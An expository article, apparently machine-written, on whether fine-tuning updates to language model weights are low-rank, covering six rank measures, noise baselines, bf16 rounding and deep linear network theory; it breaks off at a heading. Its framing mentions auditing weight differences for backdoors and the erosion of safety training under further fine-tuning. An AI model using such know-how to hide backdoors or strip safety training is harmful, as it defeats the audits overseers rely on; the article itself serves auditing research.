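# Are fine-tuning updates to language models low-rank? Consequences for auditing weight differences and for the durability of safety training

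## Weight updates and how their rank is measured

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a large, general body of text. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, improve it at programming or mathematics, and teach it to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers, arranged in matrices, that determine how it responds. Published work appears to disagree on whether the change to each matrix is "low-rank", which roughly means that the change is confined to a few directions. Some papers describe fine-tuning updates as low-rank and build efficient training methods on that idea, while others measure the updates and report that they are nearly full rank.

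Much of the disagreement about whether fine-tuning updates are low-rank comes from the word "rank", which covers several different measurements. Safety training tends to wear off when someone fine-tunes a model further, and one proposed explanation is that safety training occupies only a few directions in the weights. If fine-tuning leaves a few strong directions behind, an auditor with the weights from before and after could look there for what the model learned, including a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular input (the trigger) switches on.

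### What fine-tuning changes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most of the arithmetic in a layer is matrix multiplication. Multiplying a vector x of n numbers by a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns gives a vector Wx of m numbers. Usually, some of a layer's weight matrices belong to its attention part, which moves information between tokens, and the rest belong to a block that processes each token separately. Altaf (2026) measured 168 of these weight matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with half a billion weights, in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*.

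Let W₀ be a weight matrix before fine-tuning and W the same matrix afterwards. The weight update, ΔW = W − W₀, is the entire change fine-tuning made to that matrix. Because Wx = W₀x + ΔWx, applying the fine-tuned matrix to an input x gives the same result as applying W₀ and ΔW separately and adding their outputs.

Three kinds of training with different objectives matter here. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts with example answers. It adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each token of the answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

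In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) the model writes its own answers and a program checks them, for instance by comparing a result in mathematics with the known solution. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, write the objective as maximising the average of

R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where R is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and the KL term grows as the model's distribution over answers, π, moves away from that of a fixed reference model, π_ref. Some variants set β to zero and drop the term. Safety training can use any of these methods, with data about harmful requests.

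Which weights may move is a separate choice. In full fine-tuning every weight may change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices instead:

ΔW = BA, where B is m × r, A is r × n, and r is much smaller than m and n.

B starts at zero, so the model starts out unchanged. For a 1000 × 1000 matrix with r = 8, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers, while full fine-tuning would train a million. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change a model needs has a low "intrinsic rank", and they report that an r of one or two was enough on GPT-3, whose matrices have ranks as high as 12,288. How closely LoRA matches full fine-tuning in general is an empirical question. But a LoRA update has rank at most r by construction, whatever the data, so its low rank is not evidence about the rank of the update that unrestricted training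 would have produced.

### Singular values and energy

Every measure of rank below starts from the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of one-direction pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The number of pieces is the smaller of m and n. Each piece takes the part of the input that lies along vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and outputs the result along uᵢ. The input directions vᵢ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions uᵢ. By convention, the singular values are ordered from largest to smallest. The pieces with the largest values are called the leading directions of ΔW, and the many weaker ones form its tail.

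The energy of the matrix is σ₁² + σ₂² + …, which equals the sum of its squared entries. Write pᵢ for the share of energy in direction i, that is, σᵢ² divided by the total. Energy is a natural measure because, among all matrices of rank k, the one closest to ΔW in summed squared error consists of ΔW's first k pieces, and the error is exactly the energy of the pieces left out. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) traces this theorem to Schmidt in 1907 and to Eckart and Young in 1936. The leading directions are therefore the best short summary of ΔW as a table of numbers, but they may not be a good summary of what ΔW does to the model's behaviour.

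### The measures

Six measures are in use.

- Strict rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. The faintest direction counts as much as the strongest.
- The threshold count is the number of singular values at or above 1% of the largest. Above the cutoff it too treats all directions alike.
- The 90% energy rank is the smallest k for which p₁ + … + pₖ ≥ 0.9. A long tail makes it large, since many weak directions must add up to reach the total.
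- The entropy effective rank is exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), with qᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ. It uses plain singular values rather than their squares, which gives the tail more influence.
- The participation ratio is 1 / Σ pᵢ². Squaring the shares shrinks the contribution of weak directions, so the strong ones dominate.
- Stable rank is the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction, or 1/p₁. Only the top direction's share matters.

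If a matrix has k equal singular values and the rest are zero, every measure gives k except the 90% energy rank, which gives about 0.9k. The other measures differ from one another only when the nonzero singular values are unequal.

Strict rank is nearly useless on real weights. A tiny perturbation of a matrix can change its rank (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024, *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*), and both training and storage perturb the weights. Software therefore counts only the singular values above some cutoff, and this count is called the numerical rank. The usual default cutoff depends on floating-point precision and is far lower than 1% of the largest singular value.

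Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed the entropy measure as a version of rank that can take any value between 1 and the strict rank. It has since become common in work on language models; *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026), for example, applies it to updates from preference training. Strict rank, the participation ratio and stable rank belong to one family,

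R_α = (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α)),

with α equal to 0, 2 and infinity. The larger α is, the more the top directions dominate. For any matrix whatever, R_α can only fall or stay level as α grows. A paper that finds the stable rank of its updates below their participation ratio has therefore found a fact of algebra.

Stable rank, at the far end of this family, can miss differences between spectra. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020), a tutorial for psychologists, compares three small spectra that share the same largest term but differ in the rest. The analogue of stable rank is 2 for all three, while the analogue of the participation ratio rises from 2 to nearly 3. Del Giudice judged stable rank's analogue too insensitive for most practical uses because it discards everything below the top term. The case for stable rank is stronger for weight updates, where the strength of the top direction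 is often in dispute, but it still misses differences among the other directions.

The names of these measures are not used consistently. Ipsen and Saibaba note that the literature also calls stable rank "effective rank" and "numerical rank". Other authors compute the entropy from squared singular values. Two papers can therefore use "effective rank" for different quantities, whose values may differ by a factor of ten or more, and only the formula shows which one was computed.

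### A worked example

A 1000 × 1000 matrix with one singular value of 10 and 999 singular values of 1 has an energy (the sum of its squared singular values) of 100 + 999 = 1099. The top direction accounts for 100/1099 of that, about 9%.

All 1000 singular values exceed the threshold count's cutoff of 0.1, so the count is 1000. The singular values sum to 1009, and the formula for entropy effective rank simplifies to 1009 × 10^(−10/1009), about 986. The 90% energy rank is the number of directions required to reach 989.1 units of energy. The top direction contributes 100 and each of the others contributes 1, so 890 more are required, for a total of 891. The participation ratio is 1099² / (10,000 + 999), about 110. The stable rank is 1099/100, about 11, which matches the general formula 1 + (n − 1)/α² that Ipsen and Saibaba derive for a matrix with one singular value of α and n − 1 singular values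 of 1.

So the same matrix can correctly be called "nearly full-rank", at 986 out of 1000, or "concentrated", at 11 out of 1000. A reader who sees only one of these numbers will get a different picture of the matrix depending on which one it is.

The example also shows how sensitive each result can be to changes in the method or the matrix. Raising the cutoff of the threshold count from 1% to 11% of the largest singular value lowers the count from 1000 to 1. Removing the single strong direction raises the stable rank from 11 to 999, although 99.9% of the directions remain. Computing the entropy from squared singular values lowers the entropy-based rank from 986 to about 723.

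### What a random matrix would give

A rank measure means little until one knows its value for a matrix with no structure. That value is the noise baseline. For stable rank the calculation is short. Fill an m × n matrix with independent random numbers of mean zero and variance one. Its energy is close to mn, since each of the mn entries contributes about one. Its largest singular value is close to √m + √n, a standard result that *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) sets out for large matrices in general and for normally distributed entries at any size. Dividing energy by the square of the largest singular value gives

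stable rank of noise ≈ mn / (√m + √n)².

The variance cancels, so the formula holds for noise of any strength. For a random 1000 × 1000 matrix, it gives about 250, a quarter of the maximum. The fraction depends heavily on the matrix's shape. For a random 128 × 896 matrix, the shape of some attention matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the formula gives about 67, more than half the maximum of 128. Altaf checked the prediction against the difference between two random initialisations of that model. For every matrix shape, the measured and predicted values differed by at most about 1% of the maximum.

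The other baselines follow from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the distribution of singular values in a large random matrix. The values below for a square random matrix are approximate.

| Measure | Worked example | Random 1000 × 1000 matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rank | 1000 | 1000 |
| Threshold count (1%) | 1000 | 987 |
| Entropy effective rank | 986 | 805 |
| 90% energy rank | 891 | 510 |
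| Participation ratio | 110 | 500 |
| Stable rank | 11 | 250 |

The example scores higher than pure noise on the threshold count, the entropy effective rank and the energy rank, because its tail is perfectly flat while the singular values of a random matrix vary. Its participation ratio is about 4.6 times lower than that of noise, and its stable rank is about 23 times lower. Real updates have sloping tails, and Altaf finds that they score lower than noise on all five of the softer measures, slightly on some and several-fold on stable rank.

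Falling below the baseline is a weak test, as Altaf also stresses. Ordinary pretrained weights pass it, and so does the difference between two unrelated trained models. The baseline helps interpret a rank measurement, but a claim that safety training in particular produces updates with a distinctive structure requires a comparison with fine-tuning on data that has no safety content.

### Rounding in 16-bit storage

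Most released models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps 8 significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers near a weight w is between |w|/256 and |w|/128. Rounding to the nearest one therefore cancels every change smaller than |w|/512 and, for some weights, changes of up to |w|/256. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) gives the example of a change of 0.00001, which cannot move any weight larger than about 0.004. The changes made by individual training steps are often that small or smaller.

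The cancelled changes are lost if the training software keeps the weights only in bf16, a problem that Zamirai, Zhang and colleagues (2020) analysed in *Revisiting BFloat16 Training*. Singh fine-tuned models that control robots and found at every check that at least 79% of the individual weight updates had been lost. One model, trained at a low learning rate, succeeded at simulated tasks 4.3% of the time when the software kept only bf16 weights and 49.3% of the time when it also kept a more precise copy.

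When training keeps a more precise 32-bit (fp32) copy of the weights, small steps add up in that copy, and the bf16 weight changes once their sum crosses a rounding boundary. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) distinguishes these delayed updates from those that rounding destroys. The delay can be long in reinforcement learning, where steps are tiny. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, found that only 0.4–0.5% of a model's bf16 weights changed at each step. In the same paper, a single training step on 64 logic puzzles raised the fp32 version of the model from 17% correct to 84%, while the bf16 version was still at 19% after three steps. Changes too small to register in bf16 can evidently change a model's behaviour substantially.

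One effect of rounding on the difference between two bf16 checkpoints is exact zeros wherever a stored weight did not change. In Altaf's first round of experiments, with weights held in bf16, 77–98% of the weights never changed and the measured "update" was an artefact, so Altaf reran everything in fp32. A fixed tolerance for counting zeros misjudges large and small weights in opposite ways, because the gap between bf16 numbers grows with the weight. Zhu and colleagues instead use a relative tolerance of one part in a thousand, which for bf16 amounts to checking that the two stored values are identical. They find far more unchanged weights after RLVR than after SFT, and argue that rounding alone does not explain this, since the software they examined accumulates updates in fp32. A matrix with many zeros is not necessarily low-rank. For example, the 1000 × 1000 identity matrix is 99.9% zeros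 but has full rank on every measure except the 90% energy rank, which is 900.

The other form is small noise in the entries that did move. Suppose the true update has rank one, with singular value 0.1, and the weights it modifies are all about 0.02 in size, where neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. If the rounding errors behave like independent noise, they add a random matrix whose largest singular value is about 0.002. That is much smaller than 0.1, but roughly 450 of the noise directions still exceed the threshold count's cutoff of 0.001. The threshold count therefore rises from 1 to about 450, while the stable rank rises only from 1 to about 1.1.

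Altaf uses the same reasoning to check which directions of an update rounding could explain. Rounding alone cannot produce a direction stronger than the largest singular value of the rounding error, so one can simulate the error and count the directions above that value. The simulation overstates the error for weights that barely move, since their rounding errors before and after fine-tuning cancel in the subtraction. For small updates, a high count of directions may still mostly reflect rounding in the storage format.

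### Four claims that "low-rank" can mean

Researchers call several kinds of object "low-rank". Balzano and colleagues distinguish low-rank weights, adapters such as LoRA's, gradients (the directions of change that training computes at each step) and activations (the outputs of a layer). Even when applied only to ΔW, the term can refer to four different claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

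"Low-rank" can mean that an update's strict rank is small, so all but a few of its singular values are zero. LoRA updates meet this definition by construction, but full fine-tuning updates practically never do, because many training steps and rounding leave every singular value nonzero.

"Low-rank" can mean that an update's energy is concentrated, with the leading directions holding a disproportionately large share. Concentration is a matter of degree, and the evidence for it comes from comparing the update's spectrum with a noise baseline. The worked example is concentrated in this sense, even though 91% of its energy lies outside the top direction.

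Calling an update low-rank can mean that a few directions suffice for the behaviour. To test this, one keeps the leading directions, deletes the rest and runs the model. The result can't be predicted from energy alone. If the inputs that matter for some behaviour lie along v₅₀₀, the top direction contributes nothing to it, however large σ₁ is. A weak direction can therefore matter more than a strong one if the model's inputs align with it much more often.

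Finally, calling an update low-rank can mean that a low-rank update is enough to learn the task. Researchers test this by training with LoRA and comparing the scores with those from unrestricted training. Many different updates can produce the same behaviour, so unrestricted training may produce one that spreads over every direction even when a low-rank update would have worked.

An update with a small strict rank is also low-rank in the other senses, because its few nonzero directions hold all the energy, reproduce the behaviour exactly, and fit inside a LoRA update of the same rank. The reverse implications do not hold. The leading directions may hold most of the energy without producing the behaviour. A good LoRA score shows that a low-rank update exists, but full fine-tuning may still produce a high-rank one.

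## Why deep linear networks learn in a few directions

LoRA forces the update to have a low rank. Whether unrestricted training would produce a concentrated update by itself is a question about gradient descent, and the clearest answers concern a simplified model, the deep linear network. It multiplies several weight matrices together with no nonlinear step between them, so an input x becomes

f(x) = W_L W_{L−1} … W₂ W₁ x.

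A deep linear network can compute only what a single matrix can. Cohen and Razin (2024) explain in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* why theorists study it anyway. With two or more layers, the training problem becomes non-convex, with many minima and with saddle points, where the gradient is zero although better solutions exist. When several solutions fit the data equally well, it is unclear in advance which one gradient descent will find. Nonlinear networks have the same difficulties, but in linear networks theorists can analyze much of the problem with ordinary matrix algebra.

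Assume whitened inputs, meaning that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Fitting the desired outputs by least squares then amounts to minimising

ℓ = ½ ‖W_L … W₁ − Φ‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries and the target Φ is the single matrix that best maps inputs to outputs. At each step, gradient descent with learning rate η changes layer l by

−η (W_L … W_{l+1})ᵀ (W_L … W₁ − Φ) (W_{l−1} … W₁)ᵀ.

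The middle factor is the current error and the outer factors are the transposes of the other layers, so the error reaches a layer only through the other layers. If those layers transmit a direction weakly, the gradient along that direction is small. Most of the results below follow from this multiplication.

### The two-layer case, solved exactly

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case of two layers. They take the SVD of the target, Φ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, and call each piece a mode of strength s. Their network starts out lined up with these modes: the first layer sends each input direction vᵢ to a hidden direction of its own, and the second layer sends that hidden direction on to uᵢ. From such a start the modes never mix, and each one reduces to two numbers, the gain b of the first layer and the gain c of the second.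 For very small steps,

τ db/dt = c (s − bc) and τ dc/dt = b (s − bc),

where τ = 1/η sets the unit of time. Multiplying the first equation by b and the second by c makes the right-hand sides equal, so b² − c² never changes. Gains that start equal stay equal. The strength that the network has given the mode so far, a = bc, then follows

τ da/dt = 2a (s − a).

This is the logistic equation. Growth is exponential at first, at a rate proportional to s, and levels off as a approaches s. From a starting value a₀, the solution is

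a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

Setting a = s/2 gives the time at which a mode reaches half its strength, (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1). With a₀ = 0.001, modes of strength 4, 1 and 0.25 reach it at about 1.04τ, 3.45τ and 11.0τ. The same formula gives the strengths at any moment in training:

| Time | Mode of strength 4 | Mode of strength 1 | Mode of strength 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2τ | 3.998 | 0.052 | 0.003 |
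| 6τ | 4.000 | 0.994 | 0.019 |
| 20τ | 4.000 | 1.000 | 0.247 |

If training stops at 2τ, the product W₂W₁ is close to rank one. At 6τ it is close to rank two, and by 20τ the network has learned all three modes. The target has three modes, so the solution's apparent rank depends on when training stops.

Whether the modes are learned one at a time also depends on the starting point. A mode takes (τ/2s) · ln 81 to climb from 10% to 90% of its strength, whatever a₀ is, but the wait before the climb grows with ln(1/a₀). A smaller a₀ therefore spaces the modes further apart in time, and with a large a₀ there is hardly any wait. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, a survey by Wendin and Altafini (2025), describes how networks that start near zero learn the singular values one after another, largest first, while networks that start far from zero learn them all at once. This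 matters for fine-tuning, which starts from trained weights.

The lined-up start is artificial because it presupposes the answer, so Saxe and colleagues also trained linear networks from small random weights, on 32 input patterns with 1000 output features each. The modes now competed, which delayed learning somewhat, but the learning curves stayed close to the formula. A tanh network behaved similarly on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

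### How depth sharpens the order

The modes appear in this order because the network multiplies its layers together. With a single layer, the equation becomes τ da/dt = s − a, and every mode that starts at zero reaches half strength at the same time, 0.69τ.

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derived the general rule. Let σ be a singular value of the product W_L … W₁, with directions u and v. If the layers start out balanced, meaning that W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} = W_jW_jᵀ for each neighbouring pair, then under very small steps

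dσ/dt = L · σ^(2 − 2/L) · g,

where g measures how strongly the loss falls along uvᵀ. The exponent comes from the same multiplication as before. Gradient descent in small steps preserves the balance, and balance forces all L layers to have the same singular values, σ^(1/L). The error passes through the other L − 1 layers to reach a given layer, and that layer's change passes through them again to affect the product. The factor σ^(1/L) therefore enters 2(L − 1) times, which gives σ^(2 − 2/L).

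For equal g, a singular value of 1 changes 100 times as fast as one of 0.01 in a two-layer network and about 460 times as fast in a three-layer network. As depth increases, the ratio approaches 10,000. The gap between large and small singular values therefore widens during training, and the small ones barely change.

For three layers, the corresponding equation from Saxe and colleagues is τ da/dt = 3a^(4/3)(s − a). With a₀ again at 0.001, the modes in the earlier example reach half strength at about 2.4τ, 9.1τ and 34.5τ. These times are later than with two layers, and the gaps between them are proportionally wider. When the strongest mode reaches half strength, the mode of strength 1 has reached 0.8% of its final value with two layers but only 0.2% with three.

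Arora and colleagues tested the effect on matrix completion, the task of recovering a whole matrix from some of its entries. The hidden matrix was 100 × 100 with rank 5, and the networks could produce solutions of any rank. When trained on few entries, networks with three or four layers recovered the matrix much more accurately than those with two. Starting the two-layer networks from smaller weights narrowed the gap, but they suggest that closing it might take initial weights far smaller than anyone normally uses.

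In matrix completion the modes are not fixed in advance, because the missing entries leave the target open. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, describe what takes the place of the ordered list. They compare gradient descent with an explicit procedure, greedy low-rank learning, for symmetric matrices of the form W = UUᵀ:

1. Start with U as a single, tiny column, so that W has rank one, and train until the gradient vanishes.
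2. If no added direction would lower the loss, stop.
3. Otherwise append a new tiny column along the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and train all the columns together.
4. Go back to step 2.

The rank rises by one each time, and only when the current rank is not enough to fit the data. Li and colleagues prove that a two-layer factorization with vanishingly small starting weights follows this greedy path through its first phase, provided that one direction of descent is steeper than all the others. The result needs further technical conditions for later phases. In simulations that completed a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from 30% of its entries, gradient descent followed the greedy path more closely as the starting weights shrank.

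Li and colleagues built a 4 × 4 matrix completion problem in which one solution has rank two and a nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of 400, while another has rank one and a nuclear norm of 20,002. Gradient descent from a vanishingly small start reaches the rank-one solution. This contradicts an earlier conjecture that gradient descent from such a start finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which often has low rank as well. At least in this problem, gradient descent keeps the number of directions low even when that makes the matrix far larger.

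Greedy learning stops at a low rank only if a low-rank solution fits the data. If none does, gradient descent slows down near a low-rank saddle point and then moves on. Li and colleagues also prove that in this case, for convex losses, gradient descent from a random start will almost surely not settle at such a point, however small the initial weights.

A deeper network can follow the greedy path, learning its modes one by one, from much less extreme and therefore more realistic starting weights. With two layers, the wait before a mode rises grows with the logarithm of 1/a₀, but with three or more it grows as a power of 1/a₀. In the two-layer example, cutting a₀ from 0.001 to 0.000001 doubles the time the mode of strength 1 takes to reach half strength, from 3.45τ to 6.9τ. With three layers, the same cut raises that time from about 9τ to about 99τ.

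### At most 2r directions in each layer

This analysis concerns the product of the layers, whereas ΔW is the change in one weight matrix. In a balanced two-layer network, each layer's singular values are the square roots of the product's, so each layer's spectrum is less concentrated than the product's. At 2τ, the strengths of 3.998, 0.052 and 0.003 in the table correspond to about 2.0, 0.23 and 0.05 in each layer.

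Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Compressible Dynamics in Deep Overparameterized Low-Rank Learning & Adaptation*, proved a theorem about the individual matrices, which Balzano and colleagues make the centrepiece of their account of training dynamics. It assumes that

- every weight matrix is square, d × d, and the target Φ has rank at most r, with 2r smaller than d;
- each layer starts as a scaled orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation or reflection multiplied by a number ε, so that all d of its singular values equal ε;
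- training is plain gradient descent on the squared error above, with or without weight decay (a pull towards zero that multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step).

The start need not be lined up with the target, and ε may differ between layers. The steps need not be infinitely small either. Under these assumptions, each layer at every step t of training has the form

W_l(t) = (a part that acts on 2r fixed directions) + ρ_l(t) · (u₁v₁ᵀ + … + u_mv_mᵀ), with m = d − 2r.

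The part in the first bracket can change in any way during training. In the rest of the matrix, the directions uᵢ and vᵢ stay fixed, and all m of them share the same singular value, ρ_l(t). Balzano and colleagues illustrate this with three 30 × 30 layers, a random target of rank 3 and ε = 1. In each layer, six directions evolve separately, and the other 24 keep their orientation throughout training.

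The number 2r comes from counting null spaces, the sets of inputs that a matrix sends to zero. At the start the other layers are scaled rotations, so multiplying by them and then by their transposes only rescales. The gradient for layer l therefore simplifies to

κW_l(0) − A,

where κ is the product of the other layers' ε² and A is the target as seen through those layers. Multiplying by other matrices cannot raise a matrix's rank, so A has rank at most r. One step of gradient descent gives

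W_l(1) = (1 − ηλ − ηκ) W_l(0) + ηA.

The first term only rescales the starting matrix, which means that any change of direction has to come from A.

The starting matrix sends an input direction v to εu. The step preserves this pair only if Av = 0, since otherwise it would send v somewhere new, and Aᵀu = 0, since otherwise it would route other inputs to u. Because A has rank at most r, the first condition rules out at most r of the d dimensions of possible v, for the inputs that the target uses, and the second rules out at most r more, for the outputs. At least d − 2r dimensions therefore satisfy both conditions, and within them the step changes only the scale.

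Later steps also change only the scale of each layer along the idle directions. The output direction u of one layer is the input direction v of the next, so these directions form chains that run through the whole network. The target Φ maps the first direction in each chain to zero and has no output along the last. Φ therefore contributes nothing to the gradient along a chain at any later step, and the gradient there is just a multiple of the layer itself. Yaras and colleagues prove this by induction over the steps.

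The count also explains why Saxe and colleagues needed only r modes, while this theorem has 2r directions. If the starting weights are aligned with the target, the two conditions on v coincide, and only r dimensions are lost. If the starting weights have an arbitrary orientation, up to r more can be lost, because the inputs the target uses and the outputs it needs may not correspond under W_l(0).

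Even when the learning rate is so high that the loss keeps oscillating instead of settling, the weights can oscillate in only a small set of leading directions. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a range of such rates when training starts from small, aligned weights. The number of directions depends on the rate.

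### The other directions shrink together

It is tempting to conclude that the update to each layer has rank 2r. In general it does not. The idle directions keep their orientation, but their common singular value changes at every step:

ρ_l(t) = ρ_l(t − 1) · (1 − ηλ − η · (product of the other layers' ρ²)).

Subtracting the starting matrix from the trained one gives an update with a singular value of ε − ρ_l(t) in each of the d − 2r idle directions. This value is positive once training begins, so even in the simplest theory available, with an exactly low-rank target, the update has strict rank of at least d − 2r and normally the full d. The update is close to low-rank only if the shrinkage shared by the idle directions is small compared with the changes in the 2r active directions.

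The shrinkage has a purpose. The target is zero along the idle chains, while the starting weights send a signal of strength ε^L through them. That signal is an error, and gradient descent removes it. A small ε leaves almost nothing to remove. For three layers with equal ε and no weight decay, small steps give approximately

ρ(t) = ε · (1 + 4ε⁴t/τ)^(−1/4).

After 20τ, a network that started at ε = 0.1 has lost about 0.2% of ρ, a change of 0.0002 in each idle direction. By then it could have learned a mode of strength 1 from an aligned start. A network that started at ε = 1 has lost two thirds of ρ in the same time. In a 30 × 30 layer with r = 3, the change across the 24 idle directions then has an energy of about 10.7, compared with about a millionth for ε = 0.1. The theorem applies to both networks, with the same six active directions, but only the small start gives a nearly low-rank update.

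When the initial weights are small, the idle directions also contribute almost nothing to the network's output. Yaras and colleagues showed this by discarding them in a three-layer network of 1000 × 1000 matrices with a rank-5 target and ε = 0.001. They trained only a 10 × 10 block in each layer, which reduced the trainable parameters from three million to 300, yet the product of the layers followed almost exactly the same path during training as in the full network. Their bound on the squared difference between the two products, (d − 2r) · ε^(2L), is about 10⁻¹⁵ here.

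Weight decay pushes the weights towards low rank but the update towards high rank. It drives ρ towards zero, so each layer approaches a matrix of rank at most 2r, which Yaras and colleagues rightly describe as a bias towards low-rank weights. But as ρ shrinks, the tail of the update grows towards its maximum, which is ε in every idle direction. Evidence that training produces low-rank weight matrices is therefore not evidence that it produces low-rank updates.

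The update's strict rank is small in one case. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (Yaras, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier version of the theorem that also covers networks with only r outputs, such as a classifier with few classes. The last layer then has only r rows and blocks the idle chains before they reach the output, so they cause no error for gradient descent to correct. Without weight decay, ρ therefore stays exactly at ε in every layer below the last, and the update to each of those layers has rank at most 2r.

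How much the rank measures differ for an update depends on the size of its tail. Suppose, for simplicity, that a 1000 × 1000 layer has r = 5 and that the ten active directions of its update all have singular value 1. If the shrinkage is 0.0001, the threshold count is 10, the entropy effective rank is about 11 and the stable rank is 10. If the shrinkage is 0.02, the stable rank is 10.4, but the entropy effective rank rises to about 400 and the threshold count to 1000. A measured update with a nearly full threshold count could therefore come from a network that learned as the theorem describes.

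## Which assumptions of the theory hold when a language model is fine-tuned

The theorem about 2r directions assumes small orthogonal starting weights, a low-rank target, squared error on whitened data, plain gradient descent and no nonlinearity. Fine-tuning a language model violates all five assumptions. Some of the conclusions still hold, mainly because a pretrained network has already learned most of what the task requires.

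### The target becomes a difference

Suppose that pretraining solved the old task exactly, so that the product of the layers equals the old target, Φ_old, and that the new task has target Φ_new. At the first step of fine-tuning, the gradient for each layer is the error, Φ_old − Φ_new, multiplied by the other layers. Because multiplication cannot raise the rank, this gradient has at most the rank of Φ_old − Φ_new, even if both targets have full rank and however large the pretrained weights are. The shared shrinkage of idle directions is also absent at this step, because the network has no error along the directions that the new task does not change.

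Later steps can add directions. Take a two-layer network whose weights move so little during fine-tuning that W₂ and W₁ roughly keep their pretrained singular values and directions. Write aᵢ for the squared singular values of W₂ and bⱼ for those of W₁, and let dᵢⱼ be the change that the new task requires from input direction j to output direction i. That part of the error decays as e^(−(aᵢ + bⱼ)t/τ), and by the end of training the corresponding entry of the update to W₁ is

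√aᵢ · dᵢⱼ / (aᵢ + bⱼ).

If the difference between the tasks has rank one, then dᵢⱼ = uᵢvⱼ. Dividing each entry by aᵢ + bⱼ usually destroys this structure and gives the update full strict rank. For example, with squared singular values of 1, 2 and 3 in both layers and every dᵢⱼ equal to 1, the update to W₁ has singular values of about 1.11, 0.053 and 0.001. The top direction holds 99.8% of the energy, but all three singular values are nonzero. The update has rank one only in special cases, such as when the change runs along a single pair of pretrained singular directions.

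The theory does not settle whether the difference between two real tasks is close to low-rank. The low rank in results for classifiers comes from the small number of classes. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, usually far more than the width of its layers, so the number of outputs gives no useful bound on the rank. Balzano and colleagues acknowledge that when they apply the linear theory to language model adapters, the target is not strictly low-rank and the updates do not stay in one fixed subspace.

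### Large starting weights and the order of learning

When weights start tiny, training learns the strongest modes first, but large starting weights remove most of this ordering. In the two-layer model, modes with target strengths of 0.4 and 0.1 that start at 0.001 take about 7.5τ and 23τ to reach half their targets. If both modes instead have strength 10 after pretraining, and the new task raises them by 0.4 and 0.1, gradient descent covers half of each change in about 0.034τ and 0.035τ. The update can still be concentrated, but only because the task requires a few large changes.

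Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved two-layer linear networks exactly for a range of starting weights. In the "rich" regime of their title, the network's internal representations change during training, while in the "lazy" regime they hardly move. The solution depends on a number λ that measures how much larger one layer is than the other at the start:

W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI.

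When λ is zero and the weights are small, each mode follows the S-shaped curve from Saxe and colleagues, and the network learns the strongest modes first. When λ is very large, whether positive or negative, the network learns like a single layer, and every mode has covered the fraction 1 − e^(−|λ|t/τ) of the distance to its final value by time t, regardless of its strength. Very large weights in both layers have a similar effect.

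The formula holds only if the inputs are whitened and the difference between the layers is an exact multiple of the identity. We shouldn't expect a pretrained language model to meet these conditions. Dominé and colleagues rescaled linear networks between pretraining and fine-tuning, and found that those with a larger λ learned the new task faster and performed better on it.

Fine-tuning may not always be lazy. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies diagonal linear networks, in which every weight matrix is diagonal, and finds that the weights at the start of pretraining can shift later fine-tuning towards either the lazy or the rich regime. In these networks, lazy training finds a solution that spreads over many weights, while rich training finds a sparse one, the diagonal counterpart of low rank. There is also some evidence that fine-tuning favours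 certain features in practice. *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* reports that full fine-tuning has a strong bias towards simple features whatever the task, while LoRA favours features that were already common in the pretraining data.

### LoRA in matrix factorisation

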